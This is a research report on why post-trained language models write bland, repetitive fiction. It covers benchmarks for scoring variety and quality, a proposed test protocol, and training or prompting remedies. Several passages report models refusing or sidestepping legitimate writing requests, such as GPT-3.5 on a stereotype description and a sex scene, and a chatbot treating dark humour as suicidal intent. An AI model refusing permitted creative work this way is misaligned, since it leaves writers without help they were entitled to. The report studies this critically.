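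A safety grader would not mark down any of this, so the stories are what one would expect if safety training had shaped them. But Rettberg and Wigers look mainly to the text the model learned from for an explanation, and note that Hallmark films had very similar plots long before AI. The prompt may have contributed too. Many people asked to write a "Norwegian story" for strangers would probably write about fjords and folklore rather than a divorce in Oslo. Rettberg and Wigers studied one finished model, so their data can't show at which point in training it started writing about festivals.

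### What writers ran into in 2023

The clearest signs that safety measures interfere with fiction come from writers who used much older models. In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023), 17 formally trained writers produced 30 stories with help from GPT-3.5. They found it most useful for rewriting passages and giving feedback, but complained that its ideas were repetitive, full of clichés and too moralizing.

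Some of the exchanges show how this happened. When one writer asked for a description of a man-hating lesbian feminist artist's apartment, GPT-3.5 replied that it couldn't stereotype anyone and described colourful tapestries and patterned curtains. It refused another writer's request for more detail in a sex scene. Both responses gave reasons, so safety training is the obvious cause. The first is also a real case of the problem in the animal shelter example, because the writer received an answer that avoided the point of the request.

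The causes of other complaints are less clear. GPT-3.5 gave an attacking alligator a look of sadness, as if it regretted the attack, and the writer had to ask for alligators that were "unreadable and neutral". The model ended a story about four quarrelling friends with a triumphant joint exhibition, and the writer asked for something cynical instead. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that safety guardrails caused such endings. Ordinary preference ratings could have had the same effect if raters liked uplifting endings, and the researchers could not check without access to GPT-3.5's training data.

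Comedians had similar experiences. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) describes three-hour workshops in which 20 professional comedians wrote material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, half of them at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and half online. In questionnaires, they gave the tools an average of 54.6 out of 100 for supporting creativity, on a scale where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

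Several comedians described refusals. One whose work includes dark humour said the chatbot treated the requests as a sign of suicidal intent and stopped helping. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion. A third described the model as uncomfortable with such a monologue, though it wrote one from the perspective of a white man. This is close to a controlled comparison because the requests differed mainly in the identity they mentioned, but it is a single anecdote.

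The comedians blamed safety for only part of the blandness. Some also blamed the training data, and others thought a system that predicts likely words could never surprise an audience. Even when nothing blocked a request, the jokes were often poor. Mirowski and colleagues expected complaints about bland output and censorship, and asked about both. They acknowledge that their questions could have biased the answers, and that they chose comedians who already used AI.

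As the comedians pointed out, a writer often begins with offensive or clumsy material and then decides what to keep. A model that filters its first draft takes that decision away from the writer. A safety grader has no information about the audience or about whether a text is a rough draft or a finished script.

Filters for other kinds of text have made mistakes that would matter in a script. Mirowski and colleagues cite research in which hate-speech detectors suppressed social media posts by drag queens and posts in African American Vernacular English. Dhingra cites a 2025 paper by Mire and others in which reward models penalised African American English. A scorer with the same faults would mark down realistic dialogue between characters who speak African American English or insult each other affectionately, and polite dialogue in standard English would score higher whatever the story was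 about.

### Separating safety from helpfulness

The study with the most direct claim about safety and variety is *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), which compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, a model Meta released in 2023. Mohammadi asked each version to invent 100 customers and have each one review a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

| Feature of the customers | Base version | Chat version |
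|---|---|---|
| Ages | Under 10 to almost 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Almost all female |
| Myers–Briggs personality types | All 16 | 6 |
| Tone of the reviews | From hostile to delighted | Almost all delighted |

The chat version also varied less when completing a sentence about a computing pioneer that began "Grace Hopper was". Across 200 continuations, the average similarity in wording was 0.35, compared with 0.16 for the base version. The chat version's next-token probabilities were also more concentrated. Mohammadi found that the entropy of the five most likely tokens, which can be at most 2.32 bits, averaged 0.96 for the chat version and 1.48 for the base version.

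The experiment can't show that debiasing reduced variety, although the paper's subtitle is "The Price of Debiasing Language Models". Meta first trained the chat version on example answers, then used a reward that combined helpfulness with safety, as in Mohammadi's own formula. The example answers, the helpfulness reward or the safety reward could have reduced variety. The model might write delighted reviews because it learned to avoid unpleasantness or because it learned to please its users.

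Debiasing doesn't explain why the chat version strongly favoured customers aged 32, though the switch from mostly men to almost all women could be an overcorrection by developers who wanted fewer male defaults. Maximising an average reward explains the age preference better, because even a slight advantage for one answer can make a model repeat it. Mohammadi also discusses this mechanism, which works the same way whether the reward measures safety, helpfulness or both.

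Later papers have repeated the claim that safety is the cause. Dhingra writes that researchers widely attribute the sameness of creative output to training procedures "driven by safety objectives", and cites, among other work, the early experiment by Kirk and colleagues. But that experiment tested preference training in general, not safety training.

Janiak and colleagues came closer to an experiment on safety data. Their preference training used about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples. For every training method but one, the embeddings of the models' answers varied less after this training than after SFT. The differences were small when the researchers averaged this measure with two others. All the methods used the same mixture of examples, so the results can be used to compare DPO with PPO but not to isolate the effect of the safety examples. The researchers also tested the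 models on instructions and summaries, not stories.

An earlier PPO model, which other researchers had trained on general instructions alone, tended to write long answers, but the one Janiak and colleagues trained on the mixture did not. They suggest that the safety examples may have weakened the usual preference for length. If so, safety data can change a model's style even on harmless requests, though shorter answers aren't necessarily blander.

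A cleaner experiment would start from one SFT model and run the preference training twice, once with the safety examples and once with the same number of general examples in their place. Both versions would write stories from dark prompts and gentle ones. If the safety examples made only the dark stories milder, the model would have learned to avoid certain material. If they also made the gentle stories more alike, safety training would be reducing variety even where there was no harmful content to avoid.

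## How can a test score variety and quality together?

That experiment needs a score that falls when a model repeats itself or its stories get worse. The obvious approach is to count the different stories a model writes that are worth reading. Two designs from 2025 do roughly this, though deciding when two stories really differ is still hard.

### Why variety alone is a poor target

Shypula, Li and colleagues write in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) that "random tokens are maximally diverse but utterly useless".

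A milder version of this problem affects most comparisons between base models and assistants, because base models make many different mistakes. When Shypula and colleagues had Llama 3.1 models write programs, the base version's programs looked the most varied by embedding distance, but very few of them ran.

Separate scores for variety and quality show which of two models is better only if one leads on both. More often, the model that writes better is less varied, and someone has to decide how much quality a gain in variety is worth. The formula for a combined score sets that trade-off, so it needs as much scrutiny as the results.

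### Counting only the outputs that are good enough

Shypula and colleagues call their measure effective semantic diversity. They developed it on programs, where a computer can check both halves of the definition. Each of 108 tasks described the input to a program but left its purpose open, and each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs were the same if they returned the same results throughout. The score is

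$$\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of programs written}}.$$

If 20 of 32 programs run and those 20 do 12 different things, the score is 12/32, or 0.375. A broken program counts toward the 32 but adds nothing to the 12.

No computer can check a story this way, so an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave each story a quality score $V$ from 0 to 1 and each pair of stories a similarity score, also from 0 to 1. A pair then contributes

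$$V(x)\,V(y)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Sim}(x,y)\big),$$

and the set's score is the average over pairs. Take model A from the start of this report, which writes nearly the same story every time, and model B, which writes different ones. With qualities of 0.8 and 0.7 and similarities of 0.95 and 0.2, A scores $0.8^2 \times 0.05 = 0.03$ and B scores $0.7^2 \times 0.8 = 0.39$. Unrelated scraps of nonsense with a quality of 0.05 score 0.0025.

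The story formula has no quality threshold and only scales the credit by quality. A set of unrelated stories with a quality of 0.4 therefore scores 0.16, the same as a set of excellent stories (0.9) with a similarity of 0.8. Many readers would not consider those sets equally good.

Models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher on programs than versions trained only with SFT because they wrote many more working programs, even though those programs were more often duplicates of one another. Preference training can therefore reduce variety among good outputs and still give a user more distinct good outputs to choose from.

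The result for stories is less clear. Shypula and colleagues report a large, statistically significant lead for preference-trained models over SFT models on 100 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, but their raw results don't show one. The table averages those raw results over four Llama base models of different sizes and generations, the Tülu assistants the Allen Institute built from them, and three prompt styles.

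| Version | Quality (0–100, approximate) | Difference between stories (0–100) | Effective diversity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 32 | 73 | 9.1 |
| Tülu, after SFT | 60 | 59 | 16.9 |
| Tülu, after DPO | 80 | 42 | 16.9 |

(The last column isn't the product of the other two, because the formula applies to each pair before averaging.)

DPO made the stories better but more alike, and the two effects cancelled out under this formula. A formula that gave less weight to quality would probably put the SFT versions ahead. Both Tülu versions scored higher than the base models, but Meta's own assistants did not always. The Instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B averaged 7.5, while its base model averaged 15.3. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are more useful for understanding the measure than for judging current systems.

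The number of samples also affects the score. If a model produces only five plots, the number of distinct plots as a share of all stories can be 50% in a set of ten but at most 5% in a set of a hundred. Averaging over pairs of stories mostly avoids this problem. If the five plots are equally common, the share of pairs with different plots approaches 80% as the set grows.

Shypula and colleagues' pairwise formula for programs has a different flaw. It counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model that wrote the same working program 32 times would score 0 but could raise its score to 0.52 by breaking half of the copies. Shypula and colleagues used the formula only to compare valid programs, where this problem can't arise.

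### Giving credit only for something new

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025, not the team that proposed typicality bias) scores a model's answers by their value to a user who keeps asking for another one. Two answers count as equivalent if a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names is equivalent to the original. A program sorts the answers into groups of equivalents, and only the first answer in each group earns credit.

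Later answers count for less because the user may have stopped asking. After each answer, the user asks for another with probability $p$, called patience, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. If $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, the score for $k$ answers, called utility, is

$$\frac{n_1 u_1 + p\,n_2 u_2 + p^2 n_3 u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k u_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}},$$

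where $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is new and 0 if it is a repeat. The bottom of the fraction makes the weights add up to 1. With four answers and a patience of 0.8 it is 2.952, so the first answer has a weight of $1/2.952 \approx 0.339$.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.339 | 0.271 | 0.217 | 0.173 | |
| One story worth 8, repeated | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
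| Four different stories worth 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

An ordinary average would rank the repetitive model first, 8 to 7. Patience, $p$, determines how much variety counts relative to quality. At $p = 0$ the formula scores only the first answer, so the repetitive model wins. The two models tie at a patience of about 0.125, so the varied model is the better choice for anyone whose chance of asking again is above about one in eight.

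Utility also depends on the number of answers. *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a paper about prompting for variety, uses eight answers, which would give the repetitive model a score of 1.9. NoveltyBench's main ranking uses ten, which would give it 1.8.

The formula also rewards bad writing, as long as it is different. If a model writes one story worth 8 and then three different ones worth 3 each, it scores 4.7, compared with 2.7 if it repeats the good story. Three different pieces of gibberish worth 1 each would still raise the score to 3.4. Giving credit only to writing above a minimum quality would fix this.

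The number of groups depends on how accurately the program sorts the answers. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers themselves, trained a small language model on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. They report its accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. Errors of this size can distort the count greatly, because the program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and an answer gets no credit after a single false match. If the program were wrong 20% of the time, independently and in both directions, ten stories with ten different plots would form about 5.5 groups on average, and ten retellings of one plot would form about 2. Real errors are probably rarer when stories are obviously different or obviously the same, but a score halfway up the scale could still have several explanations.

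NoveltyBench takes its quality scores from a version of Skywork Gemma 2 27B, one of the reward models that did little better than chance on the Chinese writing pairs in *Beyond Correctness*. It may therefore detect repetition in fiction better than it measures whether the new stories are good.

The original results cover 20 models, nearly all from 2024. None scored above 4.63 out of 10, and the most varied model was not the most useful. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, averaged 6.74 different answers out of 10 but had a utility of 2.81. GPT-4o averaged fewer different answers, 2.88, but had a higher utility of 3.27.

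### When do two stories differ?

Embeddings are the easiest way to compare stories, but they blend subject, wording and tone into one number. Li and colleagues object that such measures don't specify which properties of a narrative are worth preserving, so their study measured theme, emotion and style separately.

Karouzos and colleagues show clearly how much the choice of measure matters. Judged by embeddings, the stories of OLMo 3's final Think version were far less varied than those of the RL-Zero versions. But when the researchers used a model that checks whether two texts contradict each other, the scores were almost the same, 1.12 and 1.15. They conclude that the trained models still write logically distinct narratives.

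The embeddings probably better reflect the differences a reader would notice. Two retellings of one plot contradict each other if the lighthouse keeper is sixty in one and forty in the other, so contradiction is a very easy test of variety for stories to pass.

Labels come closer to a reader's sense of repetition. A person or a language model labels each story's plot, central idea or type of ending, and the test counts the different labels. The labels can't be too broad or too narrow. "Someone returns home" would group together too many different stories, while a label that mentions the heroine's job would separate stories that most readers would call the same.

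Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, use neither labels nor embeddings. A base model reads the stories one after another, and the researchers measure how surprising each one is after the ones before it:

$$a_k = \frac{-\log_2 \theta(r_k \mid r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}, \text{prompt})}{\text{length of } r_k \text{ in bytes}}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the $k$th story and $\theta$ is the probability the base model assigns to it. The surprise drops sharply after the first story if they all retell one plot, and stays level if they share nothing. Khoriaty and colleagues average over many orderings of the stories and keep the last value, $a_n$.

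Random text would score highest on this measure, because earlier noise doesn't help predict later noise. The final score is therefore $C \times a_n$, where $C = 2^{-h}$ is a coherence term and $h$ is the average surprise per byte when the base model is given each story on its own.

| Ten texts | Surprise alone ($h$) | Coherence ($C$) | Surprise after nine others ($a_n$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
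| Retellings of one story | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Different stories | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Random characters | 8 | 0.004 | 8 | 0.03 |

These numbers are invented, and in real tests the scores were less tidy. With Qwen2.5 3B as the reader, a set with several themes and scrambled text scored 0.29, higher than the 0.19 for a coherent set with several themes. The coherent set had only three themes among its ten texts, and the reader had learned all three before the end of the set. Khoriaty and colleagues recommend looking at the whole curve in such cases.

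They also tested the score on sets of five short texts by crowdworkers. Each set contained either five different continuations or five paraphrases of one continuation. On its best dataset, the score distinguished the two kinds of set 84.6% of the time, against 89.7% for sentence embeddings. On its worst dataset, of story continuations, the figures were 63.4% and 80.3%. For now, sentence embeddings, the older method, are better at distinguishing different content from paraphrase, which is the task that matters most here.

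The new score for OLMo 2 7B fell at every stage of post-training. On NoveltyBench prompts, it dropped from 0.48 for the base model to 0.37 after SFT, 0.31 after DPO and 0.30 after the final stage. As with OLMo 3, most of the drop came during SFT. The responses were at most 100 tokens long, too short to show much about plot.

I would not use the coherence term to measure quality in a test for blandness. It only measures how predictable the text is, so a cliché gets a higher value than an original sentence. The full score partly compensates, because $a_n$ tends to rise with unpredictability. For unrelated texts, $a_n$ is about $h$, so the score is about $h \times 2^{-h}$, which peaks when $h$ is about 1.44 bits per byte and then falls. So two equally varied collections could get different scores because one has stranger prose.

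### Different subjects, same shape

Ten stories on unrelated subjects could all open with the weather and move from loss to quiet consolation. A test based on embeddings, and perhaps one based on plot labels, would give them a high score for variety, but anyone who read all ten would notice how similar they are.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, studied two such patterns, the emotional arc of a story and the way it opens. Both became uniform even in a model trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. Most researchers who propose such techniques evaluate them by wording and embeddings, so they could report success even if the stories still had similar arcs and openings. The paper tentatively attributes the uniformity to training that exploits and amplifies preferences implicit in the ratings. A mild preference for consoling endings could therefore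 lead a model to use them in nearly every story. This is early work on two patterns, and stories might well vary in others.

### Why a list of unrelated words won't do

Reading hundreds of stories is slow, so a much faster test would help. The Divergent Association Task, the word test that Doshi and Hauser gave their writers, takes a minute. Its score is the average distance between the embeddings of the nouns the test-taker lists. Schapiro and colleagues gave it and several related tests to 55 models and checked whether the results predicted performance on benchmarks of creative work.

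The word test was the best predictor of creative writing scores. It correlated at 0.49 with Arena's ranking, 0.61 with the Mazur benchmark and 0.76 with EQ-Bench, and these correlations remained significant after the researchers controlled for general ability. But none of those rankings measures variety across a model's stories. On two benchmarks that do, *Artificial Hivemind* and NoveltyBench, the word test's correlations were 0.30 and 0.06, and none of the tests was a significant predictor. Those comparisons included only 25 and 27 models, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

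The problem was that models filled each list with unrelated words but wrote nearly the same list every time. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of all 55 models and included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put "justice" in all 40 of its lists, even at a temperature of 2.

Schapiro and colleagues also compared five older base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words in 40 lists from 296 to 97. The tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B used only 13 different words in all, yet scored higher than its base model.

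High scores on the word test don't require a language model. A short program that keeps adding the noun furthest from those already chosen scored 94.1, compared with averages of 81.1 for the models and 78.4 for people. A developer who trained a model to do well on the test could easily end up with one that gives the same excellent list every time.

### A protocol for fiction

The design below combines the useful parts of these studies. The exact numbers are suggestions, and a smaller budget would mostly widen the margins of error.

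The test should use at least 50 prompts, half of them calling for dark material, and keep them unpublished until it is over so that developers can't train their models on them. Results from a single topic can be very misleading, as they were with the river metaphors. Comparing the two halves shows whether a model loses variety everywhere or only where it has learned to be careful. Adding prompts is more useful than collecting more stories for each one, because stories written for the same prompt share its peculiarities.

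Each model writes 16 stories for every prompt, each in a new conversation with the settings ordinary users get. Using the same number of stories keeps the counts comparable. The stories are also about the same length, so that long ones don't look different just because they contain more.

A second round should ask for all 16 in one conversation, because users can ask for something different. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues asked three models for a new answer with all the earlier ones in view, the models' answers were about as varied as those of eight people. But many of the prompts needed only a few words in reply, such as a name for a horse. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) tested stories that begin "Once upon a time" and found that tuned models' stories were far less varied than base models' stories, even when the tuned models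 wrote several stories together and were told to vary them.

For a human baseline, sixteen different people each write one story for every prompt, under conditions that rule out help from AI. Without these stories for comparison, similarity caused by the prompt could be counted as a fault in the model. The writers should come from many places and include both amateurs and professionals. Zhang and colleagues used eight people from their own institution, and describe the result as a lower bound on human diversity.

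Comparing one model with 16 people is right for a model that millions of people use, because its stories take the place of stories by many authors. For a reader who asks the same model again and again, the fairer comparison is with a single author, who would also repeat favourite themes. A few of the writers should therefore produce several stories each.

Each story must pass a **quality floor**. Three readers who don't know who wrote the story decide whether it is complete, makes sense and answers the prompt. A story that fails still counts as one of the 16 but earns no credit for variety, so gibberish and refusals can't raise the score. The floor should be low, because a high one would bring back the tastes that the test is meant to examine. An AI judge that gives nearly every AI story full marks would be no use here, and neither would a measure of predictability. Readers can rate the quality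 of the passing stories as usual, and the report should give that rating separately.

Trained readers group the stories that pass the quality check by plot, then again by opening and by emotional arc. Counting the groups separately for each feature prevents the model being tested from getting credit for new subjects when its stories keep the same shape. A language model could do most of the sorting if its error rate is published and people check a sample.

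For each kind of difference, the score is the number of groups in the model's set divided by the number in the human set. Suppose 15 of a model's 16 stories pass the quality floor and fall into 4 plots, while 12 of the human stories pass and fall into 9. The model scores 4/9, or 0.44, for plot. If a new training method raises the model to 8 plots, that score doubles to 0.89. But if its stories still have only two emotional arcs, compared with six in the human set, its score for arcs stays at 0.33. Repeating the calculation with a stricter quality floor is a useful check. If two models change places, their ranking depends on how much quality matters to the person choosing.

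A test can score safety separately from quality and variety. Safety graders name the rule they think a story breaks, and people check every flag. The results list violations and refusals in their own columns. A wrong flag doesn't lower a story's quality or variety score, so a false alarm can't make a more cautious story look better. Confirmed violations should earn no credit for variety, or a model could raise its score by writing what other models rightly refuse to write.

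One group of readers judges single stories. Readers in another group see four stories from each of two models, all for the same prompt, and choose the set they prefer. The groups need to be separate because a reader who has just finished three versions of a story will mark down the fourth. The order of the stories should vary for the same reason, and the data should record who made each choice so that averaging doesn't hide differences in taste.

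Readers' choices between sets also test the rest of the protocol. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't establish how much variety users want. If readers choose the set with more plots even when its stories have slightly lower individual ratings, then ratings of single stories miss something readers value, and the size of the quality gap they accept is evidence of how much quality they would trade for variety. If readers are indifferent, either the groups don't match what they notice or four stories are too few for repetition to bother them.

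## Can models gain variety without losing quality or safety?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 8B on open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Among ten responses to each request, the base model gave 8.13 different kinds of answer on average and the assistant gave 2.58, so the base model was 3.15 times as diverse. The assistant's average quality score was 5.95 times as high, at 7.62 against 1.28. (That doesn't make it six times as good, because a reward model produced the scores and their zero point is arbitrary.)

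This trade-off is unavoidable only if no method can increase variety without lowering quality. Comparing two models can't show whether that is true, but each attempted remedy tests it.

The measured effect of variety on quality depends on who scores the writing. A scorer that prefers bland text will mark down unusual stories and exaggerate the loss of quality. If a method adds variety and that scorer's ratings still don't fall, the evidence that quality held up is stronger than it looks. A scorer that can't tell good writing from poor is more misleading, because its scores will stay level even if the writing gets worse.

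### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy is a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of collapse, also proposed verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several responses and a probability for each. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the user requests. A user who requests one joke therefore gets the most typical joke, while one who requests five jokes with probabilities gets a typical range of jokes, which should resemble the range the base model learned.

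A plain request to name a US state produced California 95% of the time. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, its answers roughly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. A fiction test asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, the model wrote three times about a woman named Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing at his turntables.

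The main tests used mostly 2025 models. The table shows the average embedding distance between responses, multiplied by 100, and people's ratings of how different two responses were.

| Measure of variety | One response at a time | Five at once | Five at once, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
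| Poems, people (1–4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people (1–4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for five responses and their probabilities, produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time, measured by embedding distance. Asking for five responses without probabilities achieved 59% of that gain for stories and 89% for jokes. When people judged the diversity of the stories, however, asking for five made almost no difference, and adding the probabilities made a modest one.

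Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than those people, rated quality, using EQ-Bench's rubric for poems and stories. Averaged over the models, poems scored 61.9 when requested one at a time and 61.0 with verbalized sampling. But GPT-4.1's score fell by 5 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was judging its own poems, gained 9. A variant in which the model reasons before it lists the poems scored higher on both distance (25.8) and quality (64.7). Since EQ-Bench's rubric seems to overlook obvious endings, these scores are better evidence that the writing stayed competent than that it stayed interesting.

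In a test on versions of Tülu 3 70B, post-training evidently hid much of the model's variety without erasing it. With single requests for poems, the distance between poems fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 throughout.

In April 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, checked whether the probabilities were doing any work. They asked two models to list as many answers as possible to curated prompts from NoveltyBench, with and without probabilities. Their score adds up the quality of all the different answers and divides by the best possible total. The percentages below are rescaled so that 50 different, perfect answers would score 100%. (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message.)

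| Where the request appeared | Probabilities? | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | No | 40% | 44% |
| User's message | Yes | 37% | 35% |
| System prompt | No | 36% | 29% |
| System prompt (closest to the original method) | Yes | 36% | 29% |

Verbalized sampling did no better than a plain list, and for GPT-4o it did clearly worse. With only five answers, adding probabilities to the system prompt helped, but a plain list in the user's message still scored higher. The test didn't cover story writing, where people had noticed a benefit, but it suggests that users can get most of the variety by asking for a list.

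Answers written as a list score lower on quality, though. For a model picked at random from the 18 that Liu and colleagues tested, moving from single answers to full lists doubled the number of different answers out of 50, from 13.7 to 27.8. The average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and answers late in a list scored worst. On the curated prompts, answers also became about two-thirds shorter. The scorer, the reward model Skywork Gemma 2 27B, may just give longer answers higher scores. But someone who asks for five complete stories in one reply could easily get five short, underdeveloped ones.

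Schaeffer and colleagues also increased the variety of metaphors by rewording the prompts, while higher temperatures and negative prompting have worked less reliably. Prompting can therefore change the trade-off between variety and quality, but almost all the evidence that quality holds up comes from automated scorers.

### Learning more from unusual winners

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed the training itself. In ordinary DPO, every pair of responses counts equally, so a common kind of good story has more influence than a rare kind. They multiplied each pair's contribution by the winner's deviation $\delta^w$, which is based on its average distance from the other responses to the same prompt:

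$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\delta^{w} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y^l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $y^w$ is the winning response, $y^l$ the losing one and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the model after SFT. Without $\delta^w$, this is the usual DPO loss. The researchers rescaled the deviations so that the smallest for each prompt is 0 and the average is 1. Three stories with average distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 would get weights of 0, 0.5 and 2.5. The model would learn nothing from pairs that the most typical story wins and a great deal from pairs that the strangest story wins. The strangest story's weight applies only when it wins.

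The training data were stories from r/WritingPrompts, and upvotes determined which stories counted as better. A reward model trained on the same upvotes scored quality. The best version of Llama 3.1 8B scored nearly as high as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and its stories differed from one another in meaning almost as much as human-written stories did.

That scorer was trained on votes on human stories, yet it rated the human stories below those of the leading assistants. If it rewards polish or familiarity, the new method did well despite a bias against it. But the method was trained on the same votes as the scorer, which gives it an advantage over GPT-4o. Ordinary DPO on the same data is a fairer comparison. Most versions of the new method matched or exceeded DPO's quality score, while two fell below it.

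Five of the researchers also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them.

| Comparison | Which set has the best story? | Which set is more diverse? |
|---|---|---|
| New method against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| New method against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The rest were too hard to decide. The difference in quality from ordinary DPO could be due to chance. The judges read summaries, so they couldn't judge the prose, and asking about the *best* story favours uneven sets. Four stories rated 9, 7, 5 and 3 include a better one than four rated 7 each, although their average is lower. Chung and colleagues have good evidence of more variety with no obvious loss of quality, but not of a gain in both.

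The method also needs many stories for each prompt. When the researchers allowed at most four, the quality score fell, probably because too many winners had a weight of 0. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the score but lost some of the variety.

*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds novelty and surprise to the training objective. A reward for deviation only measures how much a story differs from others written for the same prompt, so a conventional story can score well if the others are unconventional. Rewarding surprise discourages predictable text more directly, but it can also favor incoherent text.

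### Rewarding variety above a quality threshold

Both DPO methods still learn from one pair at a time. An October 2026 study by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, used reinforcement learning to reward stories as a group. For each prompt, the model writes ten stories, and each story receives

$$R = \begin{cases} Q & \text{if } Q < 2/3, \\ Q + V & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

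$Q$ is the share of three checks that the story passes: it follows the prompt, it is complete, and it contains no remarks outside the story. Badly malformed text gets −1. $V$ runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the ten stories are spread evenly over nine genres, three tones and three narrative styles, and when they share few names. (A separate penalty discourages short stories.)

Gibberish gets no credit for variety under this rule, but the threshold is lenient. A story that fails one check and has a $V$ of 0.7 scores 1.37, while one that passes all three and has a $V$ of 0.2 scores 1.2.

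Before this stage, the researchers trained the base model further on passages from 150 books. They then added back 60% of the difference between the assistant's parameters and the base model's to restore the model's ability to follow instructions. Adding back more made the model more reliable but also more repetitive.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average on four quality checks | Complete stories | Average variety reward | Embedding distance |
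|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 92.2% | 72.6% | 0.378 | 0.125 |
| After the books | 74.2% | 11.1% | 0.570 | 0.174 |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 98.5% | 0.705 | 0.226 |
| Human stories | – | – | – | 0.297 |

(The fourth check is coherence. The distances are on a scale half the usual size.) The average number of genres among ten stories rose from about 1.9 to 3.4.

Variety and quality both went up, but 6.5 of the 6.8 points gained in quality came from a rise in complete stories. Every model had to stop at 700 tokens, and the original assistant often reached that limit before finishing. Finishing within the limit is useful, but a dull story can pass all four checks.

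The human ratings are more convincing because they don't rely on a reward model or an AI judge. Three people read each set of five stories and scored it from 1 to 5. The new model averaged 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for diversity. Nobody rated the original assistant. The nearest substitute is a version trained with a rival method, DQO, which had almost the same automated variety reward as the original. That version averaged 4.01 for quality and 2.82 for diversity, so people saw much more variety in the new model's stories at about the same quality. This is some of the best evidence that models can gain variety without losing quality, although it comes from one small model and stories of about 500 words.

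Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also reran the deviation-weighted DPO method, with very poor results. People rated its stories 1.79 for quality, and only 1.7% were complete. Only 40% were free of remarks from outside the story, perhaps because Reddit authors often add them. But they trained on the responses to 3,000 prompts, while the original study had more than 420,000 responses, and the 700-token limit probably cut off many stories. The rerun shows that the method can fail with less data and a tight limit, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

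Another experiment replaced the variety reward with embedding distance. The stories were slightly further apart by that measure, at 0.230, but much less varied in tone and narrative style. The reward for style fell below the original assistant's.

### Letting two models take turns

Wang and colleagues switch between the base model and the assistant token by token, without changing either model. In the best version, the assistant supplies punctuation and formatting. For other tokens, the base model writes when its own top choice has a probability below a set threshold, and the assistant writes otherwise. A low probability suggests that several continuations would make sense, so variety should do the least harm at those points. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text.

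Each threshold produces a different mix of variety and quality, so the researchers measured the area under the resulting curve. Across all tasks, the method scored 0.403, against 0.261 for the best alternative, and the researchers reported a 21.3% joint gain in diversity and quality. The base model is essential, since on NoveltyBench it scored 0.474 together with the assistant, while two assistants combined under the same rule scored 0.014.

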